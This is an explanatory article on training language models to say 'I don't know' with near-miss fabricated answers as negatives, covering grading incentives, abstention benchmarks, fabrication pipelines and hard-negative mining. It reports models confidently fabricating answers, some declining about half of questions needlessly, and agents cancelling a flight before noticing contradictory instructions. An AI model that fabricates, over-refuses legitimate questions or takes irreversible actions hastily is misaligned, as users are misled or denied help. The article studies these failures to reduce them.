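# Training abstention with synthetic near-miss fabrications as negatives

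## Fabrication, abstention and negative examples

Language models sometimes answer questions they have no basis for answering. A fabrication is a false answer of this sort, stated as fact; most of the literature calls it a hallucination. One proposed remedy is to write plausible false answers and train a model against them, in the hope that it learns to reply "I don't know". An abstention is a reply of this kind, given because the model lacks the answer or because the question has none. Refusing a harmful request is a different behaviour, since the model may have the answer.

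Take the question "When is Mia Holdner's birthday?" The name comes from an illustration by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, where the right answer is 1 April. Suppose that a model's training text gave the date once, in a local newspaper, or not at all. It could reply in any of these ways:

| Kind of reply | Example | Could someone who has never heard of Holdner reject it? |
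|---|---|---|
| True answer | "1 April." | No |
| Crude falsehood | "The 45th of April." | Yes, from the calendar alone |
| Near-miss fabrication | "2 April." | No |
| Abstention | "I don't know." | It makes no claim about the date |

A near-miss fabrication differs from a true or plausible answer in one small detail, such as giving a birthday as 2 April when it is 1 April. The wording doesn't reveal the error, so detecting it requires a record of the birth. Machine learning researchers call a wrong training example that is easily mistaken for a right one a hard negative. The 45th of April would be an easy negative because the date doesn't exist. Even a correct answer doesn't show that the model knew the birthday, since a model picking dates at random would give 1 April about once in 365 tries.

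Real models do answer like this. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different title that was plausible but wrong. ChatGPT's answer also gave a year that was off by one.

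### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace the guessing to both stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and they prove that errors would follow even if the text contained none. The proof turns generation into a sorting task. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half drawn at random from the possible errors, and sort them by the model's own probabilities: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The rate at which the model generates errors is then at least twice the rate at which the sorting goes wrong, minus two terms that are usually small. (One is the ratio of valid statements to errors, the other a measure of how badly the model's probabilities match real frequencies.)

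A model can learn to sort correct spellings from incorrect ones because spelling has rules, but this fails for birthdays, since no rule leads from a person's name to the one right date out of 365. In a simplified setting, the bound implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about the capitals of countries, which the text repeats many times.

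If this is right, it limits what any training on false answers can do. Telling a model that 2 April is wrong for Mia Holdner doesn't help it with the next stranger's birthday, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. Anything it learns that carries over to other strangers must be about whether to answer. The proof does not rule this out, because it covers only models whose probabilities match the frequencies in their training text. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered questions from a fixed list and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never fabricate.

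Later training could therefore remove most fabrications, and they attribute its failure to do so to how benchmarks are graded. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess at Holdner's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing scores higher however little the model knows. Of ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, nine graded this way, and the tenth gave only slight credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers use these scores to choose data, methods and models.

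A penalty for wrong answers changes the arithmetic. Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer minus L, and let p be the chance that the model's best answer is right. Answering then has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only when

p > L/(1 + L).

With L = 1 the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with L = 3 when it is more than 75% likely. Suppose it has picked up enough about Holdner to put 60% on 1 April. Under L = 1 the answer is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the model should give it. Under L = 3 it is worth 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, and the model should abstain. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 beside the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

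In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the argument published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns below apply the rule to their percentages and show how far the penalty can reorder models.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 0 | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
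|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 |

o4-mini has higher plain accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini also abstained on few questions that it could have answered correctly. When instructed to make its best guess, it abstained on only 1.5% of the questions, and its correct answers rose by about 6 percentage points while its wrong answers rose by about 56.

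Kalai and colleagues also tested a safeguard on stronger models, which answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, but its score at L = 1 rose from 43 to 52. A developer who measured only accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero when the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

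These experiments show that accuracy scores favour models that guess. They are weaker evidence that the scores caused the models to guess, because none of them compared training under different grading schemes.

### How well models abstain now

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides somewhat closer evidence, from tests of 20 models on 20 datasets. Its questions call for abstention because nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, the information is out of date, the matter is one of opinion, or the question or its context leaves out something essential. Most of these questions have no definite answer, unlike Holdner's birthday, which has an answer that the model lacks. The main measure is recall, the share of such questions on which a model abstains. Recall ranged from near perfect on one set of unknowable questions to near zero on a medical set with missing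 patient details. Going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference to the Llama models.

Kirichenko and colleagues then followed Tülu 3, an open family of models with a published checkpoint after each stage of training. Recall mostly rose through the early stages and dropped after the last one, reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably correct answers. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning also abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and often invented the missing context. The incentive argument would predict these results, but the comparison covers only a few models, and Kirichenko and colleagues suggest the reward as the cause only as a hypothesis.

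In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared three newer commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, with an open 8-billion-parameter model that they had trained to abstain. The commercial models had more factual knowledge, but on questions with no known answer the small model beat all three on F1, a score that falls with both missed and needless abstentions. Size still seems to matter little here, although only the small model had received this particular training.

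The most current figures concern factual recall. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) penalises wrong guesses but not abstentions. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the rule above with L = 1. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. By autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a score of 44 for GPT-6 Astra. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision that drops questions which had become too easy, with a net score of 67 and 79% of answers right.

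That is a very large improvement in a year, but the two figures for Fable 5.2 imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which leaves about 9% for abstentions and partial answers. When it did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. For Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, this rate was only 4%, the lowest on the list. However, a model can get a low rate by declining to answer. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, came next at 8%, and a model that declined every question would score zero.

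Models with similar knowledge can differ widely in how often they abstain. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a database of facts about people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.8% of the entities correctly. Llama fabricated on 30% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained more often. On the same test, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer about half of all questions, which spares the user many falsehoods but can also make a model much less useful.

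A fair test therefore has to catch needless abstention as well as fabrication. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents, which are models that act through software tools. It contains 263 pairs of tasks, and in each pair one small change turns a task the agent should carry out into one it should decline or query. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always declines scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models tested, at 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Models' skill at carrying out tasks was only weakly related to their skill at declining them when they should. Some agents cancelled a flight and only afterwards noticed that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other.

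### What counts as a negative

Developers have two common ways to train abstention from written examples. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they show the model a question with a target response, and training makes that response more likely. SFT can't use a fabrication as a negative example, so fabrications can only be left out of the data. The other way is to train on preference pairs, where a fabrication can be the rejected response, paired with a chosen response to the same question. Training widens the gap in probability between the two. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the usual method, measures that gap against a frozen copy of the model.

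Reinforcement learning is a third route, in which the model produces its own answers and receives a score for each. Pan and colleagues start from a scheme that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Under this scheme, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct.

Papers on these methods use the word "negative" for quite different things.

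| Pairing | Question | Make more likely | Make less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer over fabrication | When is Mia Holdner's birthday? | "1 April." | "2 April." |
| Abstention over fabrication | When is Mia Holdner's birthday? | "I don't know." | "2 April." |
| Answer over needless abstention | When is Albert Einstein's birthday? | "14 March." | "I don't know." |
| Unanswerable input with abstention as its target | When is the birthday of Mia Holdner's twin? (She has none.) | "I don't know of any twin." | Nothing, or an invented date |

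The top two rows share a question and a rejected response but train different behaviours. Pairing 2 April with 1 April teaches the model which date to prefer. Neither response is "I don't know", so the pair doesn't directly train the model to abstain. A model could learn this preference perfectly and still guess birthdays it doesn't know. Whoever writes the pair must also know the correct date.

Pairing 2 April with "I don't know" is meant to teach the model when to abstain, so the writer needs to know whether the model could have answered. A common check is to sample many answers to the question and treat it as unknown if none is right. Pan and colleagues sampled 256 answers per question. The weakness of this pairing is that abstention is better than fabrication on every question, including those the model could have answered correctly, so the pair alone doesn't show when to abstain. *Purging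 the Gray Zone* (2026), which surveys such training, lists both failures, models that abstain too much and models that still fabricate. Pairs like the Einstein one train against abstention by using it as the negative.

When an input is unanswerable, the question itself is the negative example. SFT can use it directly because SFT needs only a target response, and the developer knows that abstaining is right without probing what the model has learned. However, a model might learn to spot invented people and still guess about real but obscure ones. In *PhantomBench* (2026), a large set of questions about concepts that do not exist, a model's behaviour on these questions reliably predicted its behaviour on rare concepts that do exist. This offers some reassurance, but it does not show whether training on the invented concepts would improve behaviour on the rare ones.

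## How near-miss fabrications are generated and checked

Training takes thousands of near-miss fabrications, so developers generate them with programs and language models. In the full process, the developer picks a question with a known answer (the seed), alters the answer, confirms that the result is false, grades how hard the error is to spot, and balances the set so that no kind of error dominates. For Mia Holdner, the seed is the birthday question with its correct or "gold" answer, 1 April, and perhaps the newspaper notice that gives the date. Changing one digit gives 2 April.

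"Known" here means known to the developer. The steps don't establish whether the model being trained knows the answer, and they are the same whether the developer then pairs 2 April with 1 April or with "I don't know". Several widely used datasets also skip or weaken the check that the fabricated answer is false.

### Altering a correct answer

Code suits the method because a gold answer is always available. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) built training data for autocomplete models, which fill gaps in the middle of a file. They took 399,556 gaps from public code in eight programming languages and used the programmer's original line as the gold answer. They then instructed three models (GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) to corrupt the code in four ways. The table applies each edit to an invented Python snippet that looks up a birthday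 in a dictionary called `records`.

| Edit | Correct line | Altered line | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented method | `records.get(name)` | `records.fetch_entry(name)` | Dictionaries have no such method |
| Extra parameter | `records.get(name)` | `records.get(name, strict=True)` | `get` accepts no such argument |
| Undefined variable | `records.get(name)` | `records.get(person_id)` | Nothing in the file defines `person_id` |
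| Fictitious import | `from datetime import date` | `from datetime import birthdate` | The library contains no `birthdate` |

In each case, a rule determines which element changes, and the model only supplies a plausible name. The three models produced about 2.5 million usable fabrications this way.

Some edits can be made without a language model. For *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) altered bibliographic records to test citation-checking tools. They replaced a paper's identifier with one that doesn't resolve, or swapped the author lists of two papers. Their hardest types of altered record include titles that differ from a real one by a word or two.

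Prose answers rarely have such clearly defined slots, so developers usually instruct a language model to insert a plausible false claim. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) had a model add two or three subtle errors to each correct answer while keeping it fluent and confident. The original answers came from a collection of about 80,000 response pairs that didn't record which responses were true, so GPT-4o-mini also had to judge that. If it mistakes a false response for a true one, the "gold" answer is false.

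### Ready-made fabrications

Developers can also reuse false answers from existing test sets. In *Teaching with Lies*, Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025) used false answers from HaluEval and MedHallu to train small models that detect fabrications.

In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to write 30,000 fabrications, a third of them answers to questions. Each fabricated answer started from a question, its right answer and a passage of related knowledge. The instructions described four ways to go wrong: contradict the passage, misread the question, answer at the wrong level of detail, or draw an inference that the passage doesn't support. In one example, the question is which US highway is also known as the Midland Trail, and the fabricated answer replaces Highway 60 with Highway 70. ChatGPT wrote two candidates per question, one after receiving the instructions all at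 once and one after receiving them piece by piece in conversation. It then chose the candidate that seemed more plausible and closer to the right answer. No step checked that the chosen answer was false, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the fabrications still need quality control.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MedHallu*, used a longer procedure to make 10,000 medical fabrications. Their seeds came from PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions. Experts had annotated 1,000 of these, and the other 9,000 came from an artificial part of the set. For each question, the steps were:

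1. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote a false answer within 10% of the gold answer's length. It could misread the question, leave out essential information, give a wrong biological mechanism or invent evidence.
2. Three other models saw the false answer beside the gold one, without the source text, and each picked the one that seemed more accurate. A fabrication that fooled one model counted as easy, two as medium and three as hard.
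3. A further model checked that the false answer differed in meaning from the gold one.
4. If the answer failed, the generator tried again with feedback on what had given it away. After five failed attempts, Pandit and colleagues kept the candidate most similar to the gold answer.

Step 4 chooses the most similar candidate, which increases the risk of picking one that failed because it meant the same as the gold answer.

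### Confirming that the answer is false

Developers can check code by running it. For *Delulu* (2026), a test set built with the same four edits, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues ran both versions of each file. The original had to work, and the altered version had to fail with the error that its edit should cause. This test gives strong evidence that the altered version is false, but it takes a lot of work. Only about 5% of the files could run without the rest of their project. Of the remaining pairs, about 40% passed at the first attempt and about 75% passed after automated repairs to the setup. Three engineers then reviewed 1,957 pairs, rejecting 6 and rewriting the false line in 207.

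Erfanian and colleagues dropped this check when they built the training data. They argued that half-written files often can't run, and that the programmer's own line already supplies the right answer. But a line can differ from the programmer's and still work. Many Python functions accept arbitrary named arguments, so an extra parameter may not cause an error. For this reason, *Delulu* has only 22 parameter edits among its 374 Python samples. The training set has 12,353 Python rows, divided fairly evenly among the four types of edit, which implies about 3,000 parameter edits that nobody ran. Some of these probably work and are mislabeled. Such rows would give the wrong signal to a method that trains against the rejected line, but would not affect SFT on the programmers' own lines.

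Checks on prose tend to test something weaker than falsity. Pandit and colleagues used a model that estimates whether one text entails another, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too. They scored the fabrication H against the gold answer G in both directions and took the lower value:

E(H, G) = min(NLI(H → G), NLI(G → H)),

where NLI is the model's entailment score. A fabrication passed if E was below 0.75. Now suppose the generator answers the birthday question with "In April." The gold answer entails this, but "In April" doesn't entail "1 April", so the lower score is small and the answer passes as a fabrication. It is true, only vague.

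True answers that are incomplete or don't address the question are common among the fabrications in both MedHallu and HaluEval. MedHallu defines one of its four categories with the example "Penicillin kills bacteria", a correct but incomplete reply to a question about how penicillin treats strep throat. Misreading the question accounts for 76% of MedHallu's fabrications, and the example for that category is a true statement about vitamin C that doesn't answer the question. In HaluEval, 5,102 of the 10,000 fabricated answers to questions use the "too general or too specific" pattern. Some of these may be false, but the pattern doesn't require a false claim. Training against true but vague answers could do harm, because they are often the best that a partly informed model can give.

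The opposite mistake is to reject an answer because it contains more than the reference answer. If the reference is "1 April", a judge may mark "1 April, in Leeds" as a fabrication because the reference doesn't mention Leeds. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) documents this error across seven judge models. Telling the judges to distinguish between information the reference omits and information it contradicts substantially reduced the error for most of them.

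Chaduvula and colleagues instead told their judge to be extremely strict. The judge had to mark a response as hallucinated if the response was vague, incomplete or unverifiable, or if it lacked critical facts. Under that rule, "I don't know" could count as a hallucination, and training would then discourage abstention. A more thorough option is to check every part of the item. The pipeline for *C-FAITH* (2025), a Chinese test set, verifies the correct answer, the fabricated answer and the label for the type of error.

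### Grading difficulty

The fool rate measures difficulty by how many judge models accept the fabrication. Erfanian and colleagues showed three small models the surrounding code and one candidate line, without warning them that it might be false, and asked whether it was correct. The score is

fool rate = (number of judges that accept the fabrication) / (number of judges).

Each fabrication's score is the share of three judges it fooled. The printed instructions show the judges one candidate at a time, but a later passage in the paper describes them as preferring the fabrication to the true line, which would be a different test, closer to MedHallu's. The average score was 0.78, and 57% of the fabrications fooled all three judges. Fictitious imports averaged 0.93, compared with 0.75 for each of the other edits. A judge can often find an undefined variable from the file alone, but it needs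 information about existing packages to tell whether an import is fictitious.

The support score instead measures how far a document backs the fabrication. It comes from *MiniCheck* (2024), a family of small fact-checking models trained on factual errors that GPT-4 had written. The checker receives a document and a claim, and returns

support score = estimated probability that the document supports the claim.

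*Teaching with Lies* gives the example of a question about whether induction chemotherapy has a role in treating a cancer of the nose and throat. The gold answer was that the evidence was inconclusive. A fabrication that gave the treatment "a critical role" scored 43%, while a denial that it had any role scored 24%, so Pandit, Vinod and colleagues treated the first as the better negative. They mostly count low-scoring fabrications as easy, but one sentence reverses this and describes the easy cases as "high-grounding".

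To compare the scores on the running example, we assume that three judges see only the birthday question and an answer, while MiniCheck also has a newspaper notice saying that Holdner was born on 1 April. These values are made up, but each is roughly what one would expect.

| Answer | Judges that accept it | Fool rate | Support score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The 45th of April." | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.02 |
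| "2 April." | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| "1 April." (true) | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| "In April." (true but vague) | 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.90 |

The near-miss is hard by the fool rate but easy by the support score, because only MiniCheck has the notice. Without it, the judges can't tell 2 April from 1 April. A high fool rate can therefore reflect the judges' missing information as much as the subtlety of the edit. On real data, the two measures agree only loosely. Average support for MedHallu's fabrications was 0.30 in the easy tier, 0.38 in the medium tier and 0.39 in the hard tier.

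If "In April" was mislabeled as a fabrication, it also looks like an excellent hard negative on both scores. Selecting for difficulty thus tends to concentrate label errors. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 edits happen to be true, and that all three judges accept 45 of these along with 525 of the 950 false ones. Keeping only the edits that all three accept raises the share of true answers from 5% to 7.9%. If sharper judges accepted the same 45 true edits but only 95 false ones, the share would be 32%. Better judges therefore make the problem worse unless a separate check confirms that the edits are false. *Delulu* avoids this by running its code after selecting for difficulty and removing any edits that work.

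### Balance, number of edits and style

An unconstrained generator produces some kinds of error more often than others. In *HaluEval*, 8,330 of the 10,000 dialogue fabrications swap one name for a very similar one. Erfanian and colleagues prevented this imbalance by allowing at most 4,000 rows for each combination of programming language and type of edit, and at most 50 from any one code repository, which cut their 2.5 million fabrications to 99,886. Chaduvula and colleagues balanced the types of response pair, using 20,000 with a true response ranked above a false one, 15,000 with two true responses and 10,000 with two false ones. Training abstention would also require a balance between questions the model can answer and questions it can't.

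Extra errors in an answer can also turn a hard negative into an easy one. If a fabricated biography gets Holdner's birthday, home town and job wrong, a judge needs to catch only one of those errors to reject it. Extra errors also make the pair less informative about which detail was wrong. Yet real fabrications often contain several errors. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a set of annotated Arabic answers, 22.1% of the hallucinated responses had more than one. Kim and colleagues found that fabricated citations from published papers usually had several faults each, but the ones they had made by editing rarely did.

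Generators can also leave clues that an example is fabricated. With a loosely worded prompt, the models that Erfanian and colleagues used sometimes produced names beginning with "Fake" or "Bogus", so a model in training could learn only to avoid those words. In an early version, the false import also appeared after the code that used it, so they moved the gap to where the original import had been. Each of the three generators had its own patterns, such as overusing a certain style of verb. Mixing them helps, but two of the three wrote 96% of the final set. The length limits in HaluEval and MedHallu remove length as a clue. Whether models learn from such clues instead of the facts depends on the training as well as the data.

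Even without telltale wording, invented errors may differ from those models make naturally. *UHGEval* (2023) raised this objection to HaluEval and similar sets, and collected errors from free output instead. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) offers some evidence that the two kinds can be similar. Many of the natural model errors it examined, on Japanese questions, replaced a name with another of the same type, such as one former prime minister with another, which is very close to a near-miss edit. This similarity doesn't show that generated errors occur in realistic proportions, and the four code edits leave out common mistakes such as off-by-one errors.

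### When nobody knows the answer

If no record of Holdner's birth survives, the generator has no gold answer to alter and must invent a date. An entailment check then has no reference to compare that date with. MiniCheck would give every date a low score because the documents contain no birth date, and blind judges could only guess.

The chance that an invented answer happens to be true depends on the question. A random birthday for Holdner is almost certainly wrong, so a developer could safely label it false. But if the question is whether Holdner was born before noon, an invented "yes" would be true about half the time.

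Fabrications can sometimes be checked against an external database instead of a gold answer. Kim and colleagues had language models invent some references entirely, then filtered them against bibliographic databases. If those databases are nearly complete, a paper that doesn't appear in them probably doesn't exist. Most open questions in history or science have no comparable database.

A developer could also follow Chaduvula and colleagues and count unverifiable answers as hallucinations. The label would then mean that an answer lacks support, even if it is true. That may be enough for a pair that prefers "I don't know" to "2 April", because the aim is to discourage answering without a basis, and that includes lucky guesses. In this case, a developer could not build a pair that prefers a true answer to a fabrication.

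## What hard-negative mining shows about difficulty

Developers grade fabrications by difficulty because they expect a model to learn more from hard ones than from crude ones. This expectation predates language models and comes from work on shape recognition, face recognition and document retrieval. Researchers in those fields also found conditions under which it fails.

### Near misses and margins

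Patrick Winston introduced the near miss in 1970, with a program that learned concepts from scenes of toy blocks. *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky and Papert, 1971) describes how it learned what an arch is. The program started from one example, two upright blocks supporting a third. Its teacher then showed it a scene in which the uprights touched, labeled "not an arch". Only one relation had changed, so the program added a rule that the uprights must not touch. Another non-arch, in which the uprights supported nothing, led to a rule that they must hold up the top block. A random heap of blocks would have differed from the arch in many ways, and the program could not have told which ones mattered.

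The teacher also presented an arch with a wedge on top instead of a brick, and the program widened its description to allow any prism there. Researchers now call such a case a hard positive, meaning a right example that is easily mistaken for a wrong one. Winston's method needed both hard positives and near misses, but much of the later work kept only the near misses.

In a later lecture, Winston stressed that the program learned something definite from every example, whereas neural networks need thousands. But it depended heavily on the teacher. McLure, Friedman and Forbus (2015) point out in *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* that the teacher had to label the near misses and know how the program represented a scene. Their program finds near misses by looking for similar examples with different labels. On 60 map regions, such as bays and straits, this raised its best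 accuracy from 62% to 77%.

For neural networks, the case for hard negatives is mostly arithmetic. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network to turn each photograph of a face into a point, with photographs of the same person close together. Training compares a photograph a with another photograph p of the same person and a photograph n of someone else. If d is the squared distance between two points, the triplet loss is

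loss = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + α),

where α is a margin, which they set to 0.2. Suppose that d(a, p) is 0.3.

| Negative | d(a, n) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.5 | max(0, 0.3 − 1.5 + 0.2) = 0 |
| Semi-hard | 0.4 | max(0, 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.2) = 0.1 |
| Very hard | 0.1 | max(0, 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.4 |

Training changes the network in whatever direction lowers the loss. With the easy negative, the loss is zero and stays zero under any small change, so the gradient is zero and the network learns nothing from it. The semi-hard negative is farther away than the positive but still within the margin.

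Schroff and colleagues recommended semi-hard negatives because choosing the hardest ones early in training can make the network collapse, so that it maps every face to the same point. The example suggests why. In a collapsed network all distances are zero, so every triplet has a loss of 0.2, which is lower than the 0.4 from the very hard negative but higher than the 0.1 from the semi-hard one. They also warned that mislabelled and poorly photographed faces would dominate the hardest examples.

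### Mined passages that turn out to be relevant

A dense retriever applies the same idea to text. It turns questions and passages into vectors and returns the passages whose vectors best match the question's. A common training loss is

loss = −log [ e^s(q, p⁺) / (e^s(q, p⁺) + Σ e^s(q, p⁻)) ],

where s is the similarity between a question q and a passage, p⁺ is a passage labelled relevant, and the sum runs over the negatives p⁻. Each negative counts in proportion to its share of the denominator, so a passage that already scores low hardly matters. Developers therefore mine the collection for high-scoring passages without a relevance label. According to *Remining Hard Negatives for Generative Pseudo Labeled Domain Adaptation* (2025), early work took them once from the top results of BM25, a keyword-matching formula. A later method, ANCE, kept drawing fresh ones from the retriever as it trained.

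A passage without a label may still be relevant. MS MARCO, a standard training set, has 8.8 million passages, but annotators marked an average of only 1.1 as relevant to each question. In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) read the top unlabelled results for 100 questions and found that about 70% were relevant. For a question asking the name of a test for a ruptured Achilles tendon, the highest-ranked "negative" gave the correct answer, the Thompson test.

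Training on these false negatives made the retriever much worse. Qu and colleagues measured the average of 1/rank for the first relevant passage, as a percentage. The retriever scored 33.3 without hard negatives and 26.0 with raw mined ones. Hard negatives helped only after the researchers used a slower model, which reads the question and passage together, to discard any passage that might be relevant. The score then rose to 36.4.

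Five years later, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, used GPT-4o-mini and then GPT-4o to look for false negatives in seven training sets. More than half of the MS MARCO questions had at least one, compared with about 3% in a set of scientific papers. (They report 56% for MS MARCO, but their printed counts give 67%.) Deleting the false negatives barely changed a 7-billion-parameter retriever's average score, from 50.4 to 50.2. Relabelling them as relevant raised it to 51.8, so these passages were more useful as hard positives.

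Some methods avoid the most similar passages, much as FaceNet avoided the hardest faces. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), a survey, gives the example of TriSampler, which never picks a negative that is too close to the question.

### Negatives written by a language model

In *Don't Retrieve, Generate* (2025), retrievers trained on hard negatives written by a language model did worse than those trained on mined ones. A model could in principle write negatives that are certain to be irrelevant, but these passages were so similar to the relevant ones that some may have been false negatives. Using a larger model to write them did not reliably help.

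In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated the causes. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter retriever on roughly 10,000 questions from each of four datasets, changing only the negatives and, in their own method, the loss. They produced the plain written negatives as in *SyNeg* (2024), by showing a language model the question and a relevant passage and asking for three hard negatives. The scores below are NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the first ten.

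| Negatives for each question | Chinese web search | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 random | 66.5 | 54.5 | 76.7 | 53.6 | 62.8 |
| 15 mined with BM25 | 68.8 | 55.9 | 77.2 | 56.8 | 64.7 |
| Plain written only | 0.0 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| Improved written only | 34.6 | 11.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.5 |
| 15 mined, 3 plain written | 69.3 | 55.4 | 74.3 | 53.2 | 63.1 |
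| 15 mined, 3 improved written, adjusted loss | 71.8 | 57.2 | 78.2 | 59.0 | 66.6 |

Mining beat random choice by less than two points on average, and its recall (the share of relevant passages that reach the top ten) was one point lower. Difficulty alone therefore helped little here. Adding three plain written negatives to the 15 mined ones lowered the score on three of the four datasets, and using only written negatives ruined the retriever.

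Zhang and colleagues traced part of the problem to content. When they grouped passages by their vectors, 24% of the plain written negatives fell into clusters that contained no other kind of passage. These isolated negatives tended to be generic background text. The written negatives that sat among real passages were 15 percentage points more likely to give a specific wrong entity or wrong time. This is only indirect evidence that specific substitutions make better negatives than vague text, because "better" here means more like real passages, and no training run compared wrong-entity negatives with background ones.

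Zhang and colleagues conclude that the retriever also learned to detect which passages a language model had written. Early in training, a plain written negative contributed slightly more to the loss than a mined one, but by the end it contributed less than 0.5% as much. Its gradient stayed large, though, and became less relevant to the task. Learning to detect machine-written text would explain the scores near zero. If every negative is machine-written and every relevant passage is real, authorship is enough to tell them apart in training but useless in a test where all the passages are real.

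Their own method, CausalNeg, addresses both problems. A language model lists the requirements for a passage to be relevant, then writes a negative that fails exactly one of them, as in Winston's near misses. For example, it might swap an entity, shift to a neighbouring topic or change a year. It writes in the style of the collection, preferably by reworking a mined passage. An extra term in the loss spreads the written negatives across a range of similarity scores, so that the score no longer indicates their source.

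On TriviaQA, the improved negatives alone raised the mixed set's score from 53.2 to 57.6. The extra loss term, which prevents the shortcut, helped almost as much on its own, raising the score to 57.1. These results all come from one small retriever, and Zhang and colleagues caution that other generators may leave different traces.

Their instructions also excluded any passage that answers the question, even wrongly. Applied to Mia Holdner's birthday, with invented passages, the categories look like this:

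| Passage | Role in training a retriever |
|---|---|
| "Max Holdner was born on 2 April." | Specific hard negative: wrong person |
| "Towns keep a register of births." | Weak negative: background only |
| "Holdner turns 30 on the first of April." | False negative: it gives the right date |
| "Mia Holdner was born on 2 April." | Excluded: it answers the question, but falsely |

The last passage is a near-miss fabrication. So the study's evidence for specific negatives concerns passages that fail to answer, and it does not test false answers.

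### Captions that differ by one word

Work on image-text models shows what can go wrong when training includes near misses but no hard positives. CLIP, a widely used model, scores how well a caption fits an image, and it often overlooks a changed word. Several groups have trained it further on captions with one word replaced or two phrases swapped. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, tested seven such models and added captions that change the wording but keep the meaning. These are the scores for one picture of brown grass:

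| Caption | CLIP | Trained on hard negatives | Trained on hard negatives and hard positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "brown grass" (original) | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| "blue grass" (hard negative) | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| "chestnut grass" (hard positive) | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |

Training on hard negatives correctly put "brown" above "blue" but pushed "chestnut" to the bottom. The same thing happened on 27,443 examples with replaced words. A model called DAC-LLM ranked the original caption above the wrong one 87.6% of the time, against 61.6% for plain CLIP. When the reworded caption also had to rank above the wrong one, people scored 97%, but DAC-LLM fell to 48.9% and CLIP to 46.8%, so DAC-LLM lost nearly all of its lead over CLIP.

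Kamath and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which every altered caption was wrong. A model could therefore succeed by detecting alterations, without learning which ones change the meaning. The damage varied, though. On this test, two models trained on reordered captions were slightly less likely than CLIP to rank the wrong caption between the two right ones.

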